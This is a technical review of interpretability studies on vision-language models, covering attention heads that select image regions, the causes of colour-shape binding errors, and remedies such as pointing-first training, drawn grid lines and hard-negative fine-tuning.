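The test images are comic strips with six panels in a row, so the experimenter always knows which region the model should attend to. For each strip, Gandikota and Bau asked what is happening in the first panel from the left, then the second, and so on up to the sixth. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded how much attention each of the model's 1,152 heads gave to the image tokens of each panel. Averaged over 500 strips, this gives a 6 × 6 table for every head, in which A(k, j) is the attention on panel j when the question is about panel k. The gaze score is the mean of the diagonal:

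gaze score = (A(1, 1) + A(2, 2) + … + A(6, 6)) / 6

The formula uses raw attention, which is a share of the head's attention to all tokens, including text. Normalising it so that the six panels add up to 100% would let heads that barely attend to the image score highly. For example, a head that gives the image 0.1% of its attention, all of it on the correct panel, has a raw score of 0.001 but would get the maximum normalised score of 1.

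Raw attention has a weakness too, because a head can get a moderate score even if its attention doesn't depend on the question. If a head always spreads its attention over the panels in the same way, its score is one sixth of its total attention to the image, or up to 0.17. The best heads score above 0.5, so their attention must depend on the question, but some of the weaker ones in the top 100 may just attend to the image a lot.

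The highest-scoring heads are mostly in layers 20–28 of 36, and another experiment points to the same layers. Gandikota and Bau put a random letter on each panel and asked for the letter on a given panel, with or without an instruction to read the comic in reverse. Adding the average difference between the two sets of activations made the model count from the right, but only when they added it in layers 20–28. When they tried this for all 720 possible panel orders, only full reversal worked well (91%, compared with about 40% for the others). The model followed every order perfectly when the prompt spelled it out, so it must have a more flexible way of choosing a panel than one added direction per order. This led them to examine individual heads.

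The gaze score comes from questions that name a panel. To see whether the same heads are active when the model moves between panels as it writes a description, Gandikota and Bau asked it to describe every panel in order and tracked the attention of the top 100 heads at each generated word. Their attention stayed on the first panel while the model described it, shifted to the second within a few words of the description doing so, and continued this way to the sixth. A hundred random heads did not show this pattern. When the prompt asked for the panels in reverse order, the gaze heads' attention moved from right to left, which rules out a fixed scan of the image.

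### Forcing the heads onto one panel

Gandikota and Bau redirect a head by adding a number δ to its pre-softmax attention scores for the target panel's tokens and subtracting δ from those for the other panels' tokens. They leave the scores for text tokens unchanged.

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to text, 10% to the target panel and 30% to the other panels. With δ = 1, the target's share rises to 28%. With δ = 10, it rises to 99.97%, and the text's share falls to almost nothing even though its scores haven't changed, because the weights have to add up to one. The main experiments used δ = 10,000, so the edited heads gave effectively no attention to the text or the rest of the image.

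Gandikota and Bau tested this on 500 new strips, made with an image generator so that every panel showed a clearly different scene. They targeted each panel in turn. One question was about the main action or event in the whole strip. Another was about what was happening in "this panel", without identifying a panel. Claude Sonnet, a separate AI model, compared each answer with the strip and picked the panel that matched best. Answers that were incoherent or nearly identical to the unsteered answer counted as misses.

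With the top 100 heads redirected, the answer matched the target panel 83.1% of the time on the first question and 79.4% on the second, compared with 16.7% by chance. Four other wordings of the first question gave lower results, down to about 65%. Accuracy was 33% at an edit strength of δ = 1 and stayed between 77% and 83% from δ = 10 upwards.

Redirecting 100 random heads from layers 20–35 produced a match 14.6% of the time on the first question, but random heads from the lower-scoring half of the model did so 38.6% of the time, which makes this control less clear-cut. The gaze heads still did more than twice as well. But random sets of heads differed widely in their effects in Kadir and Sonntag's steering experiments, which suggests that many random draws would make a better control than a few.

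Redirecting all 1,152 heads reduced accuracy to 0.9%, because the output was mostly incoherent. Gandikota and Bau take this as evidence that the effect is specific to the gaze heads. A simpler explanation is that no head could attend to the text, including the question and the words the model had already written. Any edit that stopped every head from attending to the text would probably have the same result.

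#### The number of heads

The comparison with two older ways of choosing heads is more informative. "Image heads" are heads that give unusually much attention to the image, and "localization heads" are heads whose attention to the image is concentrated in a small area. Neither definition requires the attention to move when the question changes. The figures are percentages of answers that matched the target panel on the first question:

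| Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Image heads | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 150 | 75.6 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

The gaze score is clearly the best way to choose heads when only ten are used. With 100, heads chosen only for how much they attend to the image do nearly as well, though just 43 of them are also in the top 100 by gaze score. Heads outside that top 100 can therefore also steer the description, but the gaze score ranks the most effective ones first.

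Accuracy falls beyond 100 heads, probably because the edit starts to disable heads the model needs to read text. The 83.1% is the best result from a sweep on the same strips, so it slightly overstates accuracy. With 75 or 125 heads, accuracy is 76–79%.

#### Switching panels in the middle of a description

Gandikota and Bau also had the model write 300 tokens about a strip while they moved the steering target to a new panel every 50 tokens. They targeted the panels in a random order, with none in its usual place, so that a model that ignored the steering and described the panels from left to right would not match the target order. The order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the target order.

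The original scoring may have been too strict, since the model often finishes a sentence about the old panel before moving on. A second judge therefore rescored all the descriptions, reading the six segments together without knowing the schedule. This judge matched 71% of segments to the scheduled panel, but the correlation was lower, at 0.59. With random heads, the correlation was −0.14, and the descriptions followed the usual left-to-right order almost perfectly (0.98). The steering clearly works in the middle of a description, though 0.59 is the safer estimate of how closely the model follows it.

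The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3, regardless of which panel it was describing. Gandikota and Bau infer that separate mechanisms handle the numbering and the visual content. This fits the evidence from shape-and-letter strips that Qwen3-VL-8B tracks its progress separately from how it selects a location.

### Redirecting attention in photographs

Photographs have no panels, so Gandikota and Bau used the boxes that mark objects in the COCO dataset. They redirected the same 100 heads to the tokens inside one box and asked the model for the main object "in this part of the image". A judge checked whether the answer named the object's category.

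| Object size | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| All | 76.5% | 25.9% |

The random heads probably do best on large objects because a large object is often the main one in the photograph, and the model would name it without any steering. The result for small objects is too favourable because Gandikota and Bau left out boxes of less than 750 pixels, which cover only a few image tokens. This removed about four fifths of the small objects. Even so, heads chosen with comic strips can direct the model to an arbitrary region of an ordinary photograph.

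### Search heads in a model that points

Molmo-7B writes each object's coordinates as it counts, so its text shows the path it takes through an image. Its training rewarded correct coordinates but did not supervise where it attended.

Haputhanthri and colleagues compared the coordinates the model wrote with the centre of its attention. For each generated token, they discarded attention weights below 90% of the largest and took the weighted average position of the rest. They then averaged these positions over the tokens that make up one point. The attention centre was closest to the written coordinates in layer 19.

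Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether attention determines the coordinates by replacing one object's attention map with another's, layer by layer. The effect on the coordinates also peaked sharply in layer 19, and most of it came from a few heads there, which they call search heads.

Replacing one map at a time had shown that Molmo counts in a fixed order and keeps a record of what it has counted. Swapping two maps shows how the order and the record work together. Suppose an image has twelve objects, numbered in the model's usual order, and the maps for objects 3 and 7 are swapped. The model counts 1 and 2, jumps to 7, and continues with 8, 9 and 10. At the seventh step, it gets the map for object 3 and counts that object. It then resumes from 10, the furthest object it has reached, rather than from 3, its last location, so it misses 4, 5 and 6. At least in this case, the model seems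 to record how far it has got in the order rather than which objects it has counted.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B also has search heads, although the evidence comes from only 37 replacements in 13 images. When Haputhanthri and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the image, accuracy dropped substantially, while blocking random or low-scoring heads did little harm, so the model needs the search heads for the task.

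Search heads and gaze heads may overlap with the feature retrieval heads that Assouel and colleagues found. In Qwen2-VL, the ten strongest gaze heads are in layers 19–24, mostly within the range of layers where the feature retrieval heads are found. Shared layers don't prove the heads are the same, but comparing the lists head by head would be an easy check.

### Results in other model families

Gandikota and Bau repeated the comic test in nine more models. For each one, the table gives the number of heads that worked best:

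| Model | Heads redirected | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3% | 26.7% |
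| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

In Qwen2-VL, redirecting random heads scored zero because it made nearly all of the output incoherent, so the score doesn't show that those heads have no influence over the region described. In InternVL3.5, random heads scored higher than gaze heads when the edit covered only 25 heads (30% against 14%) or 50 heads (41% against 36%). Gaze heads scored higher only in larger sets, so the evidence for a small specialised group is weaker in that model than its best result suggests.

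### Why gaze steering is weak in LLaVA

The 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B seems to conflict with the position ID edits, which redirected the same model successfully. But the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Gaze steering | Edit with two animals | Edit to image keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible targets | six panels | two animals | coloured shapes |
| What changes | attention weights | location code in head outputs or queries | location code in the image tokens' keys |
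| Settings | best number of heads | best strength and number of heads | fixed in advance |
| What counts as success | a description that fits the target panel | the predicted colour | the predicted colour |

The number of targets explains part of the gap. If steering works on a fraction s of trials and the model otherwise picks a panel at random, 39.0% accuracy with six panels implies that s is about 27%. With two targets, the same s would give about 63% accuracy. Assouel and colleagues got more than 79% with the two animals, so something else must contribute.

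A plausible second reason is that the interventions differ. Editing a position ID still lets the head divide its attention between image and text, while the mask blocks its access to text. LLaVA-1.5-13B reached its best result with 160 heads redirected, a tenth of its total, and with about that many redirected, 12–17% of its answers were incoherent.

The comic test also requires more than the animal and coloured-shape tests, where LLaVA only has to produce one colour word. It has to recognise a scene and describe it well enough for a judge to identify the panel. LLaVA also had to work from a distorted picture. Its image processor would have cropped the strip to roughly one panel, so Gandikota and Bau squeezed the whole strip into a square, which made everything look six times narrower. The distortion can't be the full explanation, because Ovis and InternVL3.5 also got squeezed strips and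 reached 63–69%. A useful control would be to ask LLaVA about each squeezed panel in words, without steering, to see how well it can describe them.

#### The hypothesis about frozen encoders

Gandikota and Bau suggest a different cause. In the models where steering works well, the developers trained the image encoder together with the language model. They say the encoder was frozen in LLaVA and Bunny, meaning its weights stayed fixed, so its image tokens might be too diffuse for a small set of heads to learn to pick out one region. They present this as a hypothesis and support it by comparing Ovis with Bunny. Both use the same type of encoder, but only Ovis's developers trained it further. Steering reaches 68.7% in Ovis and 8.3% in Bunny. The two models also differ in their language models and much of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training the encoder.

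LLaVA-NeXT was probably misclassified as having a frozen encoder. The developers' model card, from LLaVA (2024), lists the full model as trainable in the second stage of training. For a later baseline with the same kind of encoder, LLaVA gives the encoder its own learning rate, a tenth of the language model's, which a frozen encoder would not need. If LLaVA-NeXT-7B had a trained encoder, its 35.3% counts against the hypothesis. The edits to image keys are also a problem for the hypothesis, because they worked in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder was frozen. The language model can evidently find an object's tokens by location without a trained encoder. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and run the comic test on both versions.

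*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that LLaVA-NeXT relies on a small set of heads to find objects. The researchers asked eleven VLMs to draw a box around an object described in words. They ranked heads by how much attention the generated tokens gave to the correct region, which is close to a gaze score measured while the model writes its answer. Disabling the top 20 heads greatly reduced accuracy in every model, while disabling 20 random heads had little effect.

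In an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 5.8%. The 20 heads came from the ranking for Magma-8B, a different VLM built on the same language model. Some of the mechanism for finding objects may therefore come from the language model, or from the way such models adapt to images, rather than from a particular encoder. This LLaVA-NeXT has a different language model from the usual 7-billion-parameter version, and editing the heads that a model needs for finding an object may still be a poor way to steer it. Even so, Gandikota and Bau's conclusion that the LLaVA family has no comparable mechanism looks too strong, because their results show only that this particular edit steers LLaVA poorly.

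### Control over the region, not over its features

Redirection shows that a set of heads can determine which region a model describes, but not that the model joins colours and shapes correctly within that region. If a panel shows a girl in a red coat with a blue umbrella and the steered answer mentions a blue coat and a red umbrella, the judge will still pick the right panel. The COCO test scores only the object's name.

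In one of Gandikota and Bau's examples, the model named the right animal but combined features of two panels, a mistake that this scoring would probably miss. As the target moved from an underwater panel to one with a polar bear, the model described an underwater scene with coral, "a school of icebergs" and the bear. It had just written about a school of fish, so "a school of" probably came from its own text, which the heads outside the gaze set could still attend to.

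Park and colleagues disabled 20 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which lowered its accuracy on questions about objects' attributes, such as colour, from 74.8% to 51.0%. Disabling random heads lowered it only to 74.3%. The model therefore depends on these 20 heads to get attributes right. But Park and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by type, so they may be binding errors, guesses or, as in one of their examples, claims that the object isn't clearly visible.

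Steering attention within a panel that contains a red square and a blue circle could test binding more directly. Forcing the heads to attend to the whole panel would mix information from both objects, which could lose the pairing of colour and shape. Forcing them to attend only to the circle's tokens should make the model output "blue circle" more reliably. If it still sometimes output "red circle", the cause could not be those heads attending to the wrong object.

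## Errors in retrieval and attempts to reduce them

In an image of a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, both words in "red square" match one object, and one of the words matches each of two others. A model that uses those words to look up a location may get a mixture of the three objects' locations. If the three-stage account of Assouel and colleagues is right, many binding errors should begin in this lookup, before the model retrieves the wrong colour or shape.

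### How shared features blur a location

In an invented example, a retrieval head at "red square" adds 2 to an object's attention score for each feature the object shares with the description. After the softmax, the red square gets 78% of the attention, the red circle and the blue square get about 10% each, and the blue circle gets 1%. If the other three objects had nothing in common with the red square, it would get 95%. The head copies position IDs in these proportions, so in the first, low-entropy scene, about a fifth of what it copies comes from the wrong objects.

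Misdirected attention accumulates over a description. After "a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a", the model has to find the location that the descriptions haven't covered. The total attention from the three descriptions is 0.90 to 0.99 for each named object and 0.22 for the blue circle. If the four objects shared no colour or shape, the totals would be 0.98 and 0.05. The blue circle still has the lowest total, but the margin shrinks from 0.93 to 0.67, so noise elsewhere in the model can more easily lead it to choose the wrong object. The problem is worse in larger grids. With three colours and three shapes, only 62% of the attention goes to the right object, compared with 87% for nine objects that share no colour or shape.

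Assouel and colleagues looked for this blurring by running their representational similarity analysis separately on low-entropy and high-entropy scenes. In low-entropy scenes, where objects share features, position was less distinct both at the commas after the named objects, where the result of retrieval should appear, and at the last token, where the model selects the target.

This result fits the account well, but it compares two kinds of scene rather than correct and incorrect answers. Low-entropy scenes could blur position codes and also cause errors for an unrelated reason. Comparing correct and incorrect trials within the low-entropy scenes would be a stricter test. The last-token result could also reflect weaker encoding of the named positions rather than weaker selection of the target.

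The published plots may help explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B beats the 7-billion-parameter version on low-entropy scenes, although the two are about level on high-entropy ones. Judging by the plots' scales, the correlation with position at the commas peaks at around 0.7–0.8 in the smaller model and 0.3–0.4 in the larger one. A weak position code might be good enough when the objects are distinct but fail when they overlap. This is only a guess based on two models, and the larger one may store the named objects' locations at a different word.

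### Attention to similar distractors

Haputhanthri and colleagues measured attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B during visual search. Each image had 50 coloured letters, made up of one target and three groups of 16 or 17 distractors. One group shared the target's colour, one shared its shape, and one shared neither. Averaged over 50 to 60 images, distractors that shared a feature with the target got more attention than those that didn't. The groups were almost the same size, so group size doesn't explain the difference. Largely compositional codes would produce this pattern, because a query for a green T partly matches every green letter and every T.

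Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that this interference causes the binding errors. But attention to similar distractors isn't necessarily a mistake, since anyone looking for a green T has good reason to check the green letters and the other Ts. It leads to an error only if the model then combines features from several of them. The averages cover all the images, so they don't show whether attention was more scattered when the model answered wrongly.

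### Patching in clearer position IDs

If blurred position IDs cause errors, clearer ones should prevent some of them. To test this, Assouel and colleagues averaged the output of the top selection heads over successful trials on high-entropy scenes, producing one clean vector for each grid position. They then ran the models on low-entropy scenes and replaced the same heads' output with these vectors.

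| Model | Low-entropy accuracy | With the patch | Gain (points) | Gap to high-entropy scenes (points) | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.5% | 32.1% | 4.6 | 42.8 | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 41.2% | 51.6% | 10.4 | 33.8 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.0% | 80.1% | 11.1 | 22.2 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% | 62.3% | 11.1 | 38.7 | 29% |

All four models improved, which is causal evidence that faulty position IDs account for some of the errors. When the patch corrects an answer, the image tokens must already have contained the target's colour and shape, and the later heads must have been able to retrieve them.

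However, the patch raises accuracy only if the experimenter inserts the clean vector for the target's position, and choosing that vector requires knowing the answer. The experimenter therefore makes the selection and the model carries out only the rest, so the patch does not repair selection. The same was true when Assouel and colleagues added position IDs to help models with questions about spatial relations.

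Two controls would make the result more informative. The first is to build the clean vectors from successful low-entropy trials. If these worked equally well, the benefit would come from supplying the right position, and little of it would come from the greater clarity of high-entropy codes. The second is to insert the vector for a wrong position, which should make the model describe the object there.

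#### The part of the gap that remains

The patch leaves between 50% and 89% of the gap, possibly because it has only partial control. Heads outside the chosen set still pass on the blurred location, and the later heads may follow them. The results give this some support, since the models rank in nearly the same order by share of the gap recovered as by the score of their strongest selection head in the earlier patching experiments. If weak control is the main limitation, the percentages in the table are lower bounds on how much of the problem comes from selection.

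Assouel and colleagues suggest instead that LLaVA-1.5-7B gained less because its clean vectors were less precise to begin with, since it gets only 70.3% of high-entropy scenes right. This may be part of the reason, but they built the vectors from successful trials only, which should have removed many of the bad ones. LLaVA-1.5-13B also gained more than twice as much, even though it is less than five points better on high-entropy scenes.

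Some errors may also come from later steps. In the two-by-two grid, "blue" fits two objects, so a model that correctly begins with "blue" still has to choose between "circle" and "square". In a high-entropy scene, the colour alone would identify the target. A patch that affects only the first word of the answer would not make the choice of shape easier. Sorting the remaining errors by whether the first or second word is wrong would show how many come from that choice.

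### Training a model to point first

A model could also write down a location before it describes what is there. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to do this. In their point-to-answer format, the model gives the coordinates and then the shape and colour of each object in turn, and finishes with the answer in square brackets. For comparison, they trained the same model to give only the answer, updating all of its weights in both cases.

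#### Visual search

The training set for visual search had 2,000 scenes of 50 letters, each with one target or none. The targets were six combinations of color and letter, such as a red L or a green T. The test scenes used ten other combinations as targets, such as a green L, and contained 1, 2, 10, 30, 40 or 50 copies of the target.

With one target, the direct-answer model and the pointing model were both almost perfect. With more targets, only the pointing model stayed accurate, even though extra targets should make the task easier. Haputhanthri and colleagues infer that the direct-answer model never learned to search and relied on statistical regularities in its training scenes.

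That may understate what the direct-answer model learned. It handled the test scenes with one target, which already used new combinations of colour and shape. It seems to have learned something about colour and shape that carries over to unfamiliar pairs, but only in scenes that otherwise look like the training scenes. An image with 50 identical letters looks nothing like them.

The pointing model's task is also easier when there are many targets. Its instructions are to stop as soon as it finds one, so in an image that contains only targets it needs to describe only one letter. This doesn't explain why it succeeds when there is only one target, since it may then have to list dozens of letters before finding it.

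The search test is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. All the test conditions that the paper lists contain at least one target, so a model that mistakes a green F for a green L still gives the right answer, "true". Scenes without a target would catch these false combinations. A more direct check would be to compare the colours and shapes in the model's written list with the objects at the listed coordinates.

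#### Counting

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to count on scenes with up to 10 objects and tested them on scenes with 11 to 15. They also trained on scenes with medium object diversity and tested on high diversity, and the other way round. The pointing model did well in every condition, but the direct-answer model fell to 0% on the larger counts.

The direct-answer model's score of exactly 0% probably reflects how it was trained to answer more than it reflects binding. Its answers in training never went above 10, and if it learned to choose only among those numbers, it couldn't get any of the larger scenes right. The pointing model is less limited in this way because it can take the total from the last item in its own numbered list.

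When the models were trained on 21,699 photographs with 1 to 10 objects, pointing again transferred better to larger counts. But people in a crowd are much harder to point at than coloured shapes on a plain background, and both models struggled even with the counts they had trained on.

#### Which part of pointing helps

Pointing makes the model write many more words before it answers, and the extra computation could be useful whatever the words are. To check this, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained several variants on counting:

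| What the model writes before the count | What the variant tests |
|---|---|
| coordinates, then shape and colour, for each object | the full method |
| dots in place of coordinates, then shape and colour | whether listing the objects is enough |
| shape and colour, then coordinates | whether the order matters |
| only a row of dots | whether extra tokens are enough |
| the full format with objects in random order | whether a fixed route through the image matters |

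The full method did best, and Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B showed similar trends. It makes sense that putting the coordinates first helps. The model writes from left to right, so it can use the location to look up the shape and colour only if the location is already written. The order also matches Assouel and colleagues' finding that, at the last token, position appears several layers before features.

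After training, the model paid much less attention to distractors in the search task and more to the target. Its attention also lined up more closely with the object it was describing. The untrained model moved its attention from object to object to some extent when given the same prompt, so training seems to have strengthened something the model already did. This fits the discovery of search heads in the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

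The main practical limitation is that the model was trained to imitate a perfect list of the objects in each scene. A program drew the synthetic scenes, so it could also output every object's coordinates, shape and colour. Haputhanthri and colleagues acknowledge that producing such lists is unlikely to be feasible for a broad range of tasks. They suggest looking for ways to teach serial attention without them, as reinforcement learning does for reasoning in text.

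### Drawing lines on the image

Izadi and colleagues changed the image rather than the model. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan the image row by row, so that fewer objects would compete at any one time. Campbell and colleagues had achieved something similar with GPT-4v by splitting a scene into separate images, but this method needs only one image and one query.

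The task closest to binding was a full description of 2D scenes. The numbers are edit distances, so lower is better, and each cell gives the result without and with the lines and the added instruction:

| Model | 10 objects | 15 objects | 20 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 → 0.67 | 1.79 → 1.48 | 3.32 → 2.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.68 → 3.12 | 2.89 → 2.24 | 1.45 → 1.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.03 → 2.29 | 3.19 → 3.99 | 5.74 → 6.89 |
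| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.38 → 4.24 | 7.71 → 7.35 | 12.29 → 10.59 |

Three of the models improved and Llama 4 Scout got worse at every size. In 3D scenes, the average error fell for Claude and Qwen, rose for Llama and hardly changed for GPT-4o.

Claude's improvement on 10 objects is proportionally the largest in the table and also the hardest to interpret. Without the lines, Claude made about three times as many errors with 10 objects as with 20, whereas the other three models made fewer errors with 10. Crowding can't explain this, so something else must have gone wrong in the smaller scenes. For example, Claude may have listed objects that weren't there, and the lines may have helped with that problem instead of with binding.

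#### Search and counting with lines

Gains on visual search were larger. In 2D scenes, the average harmonic-mean score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 for GPT-4o and from 0.34 to 0.66 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer frontier models have less to gain, since Wick found that two of them were almost perfect on crowded letter displays without any lines.

Counting accuracy in 2D scenes rose from 12% to 39% for GPT-4o and from 6% to 41% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen's gain needs a closer look, because its accuracy with lines went up and down with the number of objects:

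| Objects in the scene | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with lines | 41% | 45% | 13% | 59% | 10% | 77% |

A model that counts shouldn't be much more accurate with 20 objects than with 18. Qwen's high scores at 12, 16 and 20 suggest that it often reported the same number of objects for each of the four rows, which made its totals multiples of four. This doesn't explain its score of 41% at ten objects. GPT-4o's scores decline fairly steadily from 65% to 26%, which looks more like real counting.

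#### More lines are not always better

Izadi and colleagues also tried other layouts with GPT-4o:

| Layout | Description error | Counting accuracy | Search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lines | 1.81 | 16.9% | 0.48 |
| Numbered rows | 1.61 | 31.6% | 0.73 |
| Rows without numbers | 1.71 | 19.1% | 0.70 |
| Columns | 2.00 | 16.7% | 0.76 |
| Full grid | 2.43 | 17.4% | 0.72 |

Every layout helped with search by about the same amount, but a full grid made descriptions clearly worse. If lines helped only by leaving fewer objects in each region, the grid should have done best. Perhaps more regions give the model more chances to lose its place, or to list an object twice because a line runs through it. The numbers beside the rows produced most of the gain in counting, which suggests that the labels matter as well as the lines.

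Instructions without lines don't seem to be enough. When GPT-4o was prompted to divide an unmarked image into four horizontal sections and list the objects in each, its descriptions were worse than when the lines were drawn on the image. Telling the model to think step by step also worked less well than the lines on all four of the paper's tasks.

### Grounding IDs

*Uncovering Grounding IDs* (Hasani, Izadi and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some of the same researchers, proposes that labels help because visual marks lead the model to create "Grounding IDs", internal identifiers that tie objects to the marked region they are in, across image and text.

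*Uncovering Grounding IDs* illustrates a setup in which each region of the image contains a symbol such as @, # or $, and the prompt mentions the same symbols. Suppose a red square is in the region marked # and a blue circle is in the one marked $. The square's image tokens and the text token "#" would share one identifier, and the circle's image tokens and the text token "$" would share another. When the model writes about region #, its attention heads can attend to tokens with the matching identifier instead of the circle's tokens.

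Hasani and colleagues give three pieces of evidence. First, the vectors of objects and symbols from the same region were more closely aligned than those from different regions, and the marks brought image and text vectors closer together overall. Second, attention between related parts of the image and text became stronger. Third, interventions on the activations indicated that the identifiers control which symbol the model links to an object. Papernotes' *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, a third-party summary of the paper, gives an accuracy of 0.98 for the experiments that swapped activations.

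Grounding IDs resemble the markers that Saravanan and colleagues exchanged between objects in an image and items in a text. But with Grounding IDs, the experimenter's marks create the regions, so the results don't show that a model divides up an unmarked picture the same way. Each symbol also has a location, so an identifier for "region #" might be largely a position ID for that part of the image. Moving the symbols to different regions from one image to the next would help distinguish an identifier tied to the symbol from one tied to its position.

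The proposal also implies a limit, because an identifier that stands for a whole region can't distinguish two objects inside it. With 20 objects in four rows, each row contains five on average, and the model still has to tell those five apart some other way. This may be why the lines reduce errors in descriptions but don't come close to eliminating them. Hasani and colleagues found that the marks also reduced hallucinations, but a model can stop mentioning absent objects without getting any better at matching colours to shapes.

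### Fine-tuning on wrong answers that are almost right

The remaining approach is to train a model on the mistakes it should avoid, using "hard negatives", which are wrong answers that differ from the correct one in a single detail. Chodavarapu trained three models on 1,996 multiple-choice questions about photographs, 471 of them about colour. One of the wrong options in a colour question is usually another object's colour, so this training targets binding fairly directly.

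The training gives each answer a score s, which is higher the more probable the model finds the words of that answer. Besides rewarding a high score for the correct answer, s⁺, it adds a penalty for each of the two wrong answers:

L_contrast = ½ Σₖ max(0, 0.5 − s⁺ + sₖ⁻)

The penalty disappears once the correct answer leads by at least 0.5. Another term rewards ranking the correct answer first. Chodavarapu's original version had a serious flaw, because 97% of the positions it scored were placeholders for the image, which are the same for every answer. The results below come from a corrected version that scores only the answer's words.

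The table gives accuracy on the 105 colour questions in the test set, before and after training. Accuracy with the grey image shows how well a model can do by guessing from the text.

| Model | With the photograph | With a grey image | Difference made by the photograph (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% → 72.4% | 50.5% → 54.3% | 22.8 → 18.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.0% → 79.0% | 51.4% → 56.2% | 27.6 → 22.8 |
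| Idefics2-8B | 73.3% → 79.0% | 52.4% → 59.7% | 20.9 → 19.3 |

Only Idefics2 improved on the real task, by the equivalent of six questions, and it improved more without the photograph. In all three models, the photograph contributed less after training than before. The models apparently learned which colours tend to be correct in this kind of question. Chodavarapu finds no evidence of better visual binding in LLaVA-1.5 or Idefics2. LLaVA-NeXT gained significantly on the benchmark as a whole, but the gain came from spatial and counting questions, not colour questions.

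Before training, LLaVA-1.5 made 28 errors on the colour questions, and in 21 of them it chose the option meant to be another object's colour. Not all 21 were failures of binding, because when a photograph had no other object with a labelled colour, the question used a random colour instead. The training was meant to reduce this type of error, but the model made about as many mistakes afterwards.

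The penalties also made no measurable difference. LLaVA-1.5 scored 72–73% on colour whether it was trained with either penalty, with both, or with ordinary training on the correct answers alone.

The training raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on an independent set of questions about spatial relations from 62.8% to 85.9%, and most of this gain required spatial questions in the training set. The models showed no progress on colour, but a test of 105 questions could easily miss a small improvement. They also started at 73–79%, which is much better than LLaVA-1.5 does on low-entropy grids. Objects in photographs often have a usual colour, so a model can sometimes guess it from the text. The same training on coloured shapes, where such guessing doesn't help, would be a fairer test of whether hard negatives can teach binding.

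### What the remedies suggest about the cause

| Remedy | Source of the location | What the result suggests about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patching selection heads | the experimenter | Some come from choosing the wrong place, with the right features still available. |
| Pointing before answering | the model's own text | Handling one location at a time reduces interference. |
| Lines and symbols | labelled regions of the image | Interference falls when the model can refer to part of the scene. |
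| Training on hard negatives | none | Discouraging the wrong colour doesn't teach the model where to find the right one. |

The remedies that helped all give the model a usable location, whereas hard-negative training only indicates which answer was right. The direct-answer model in the pointing experiments also learned from answers alone, and it did well only on scenes like those it had trained on. These results suggest that models often have the features they need but fail to retrieve them from the right location.

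The four remedies can be compared only loosely, because no single task covers them all. The experiments on pointing and on lines both included visual search and counting, but with different scenes and prompts. Pointing and hard-negative training differ in their images and amount of training, as well as in whether they involve locations. Lines might also help by changing how the encoder represents the objects, before the language model selects anything.

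Testing each remedy on the missing-object task with low-entropy scenes would make the comparison much cleaner. Besides accuracy, researchers could measure how distinct the position IDs are at the commas and the last token. If lines or pointing made the IDs more distinct, they would be correcting the fault that Assouel and colleagues identified. If accuracy rose while the IDs remained indistinct, the model would be getting the location in another way.
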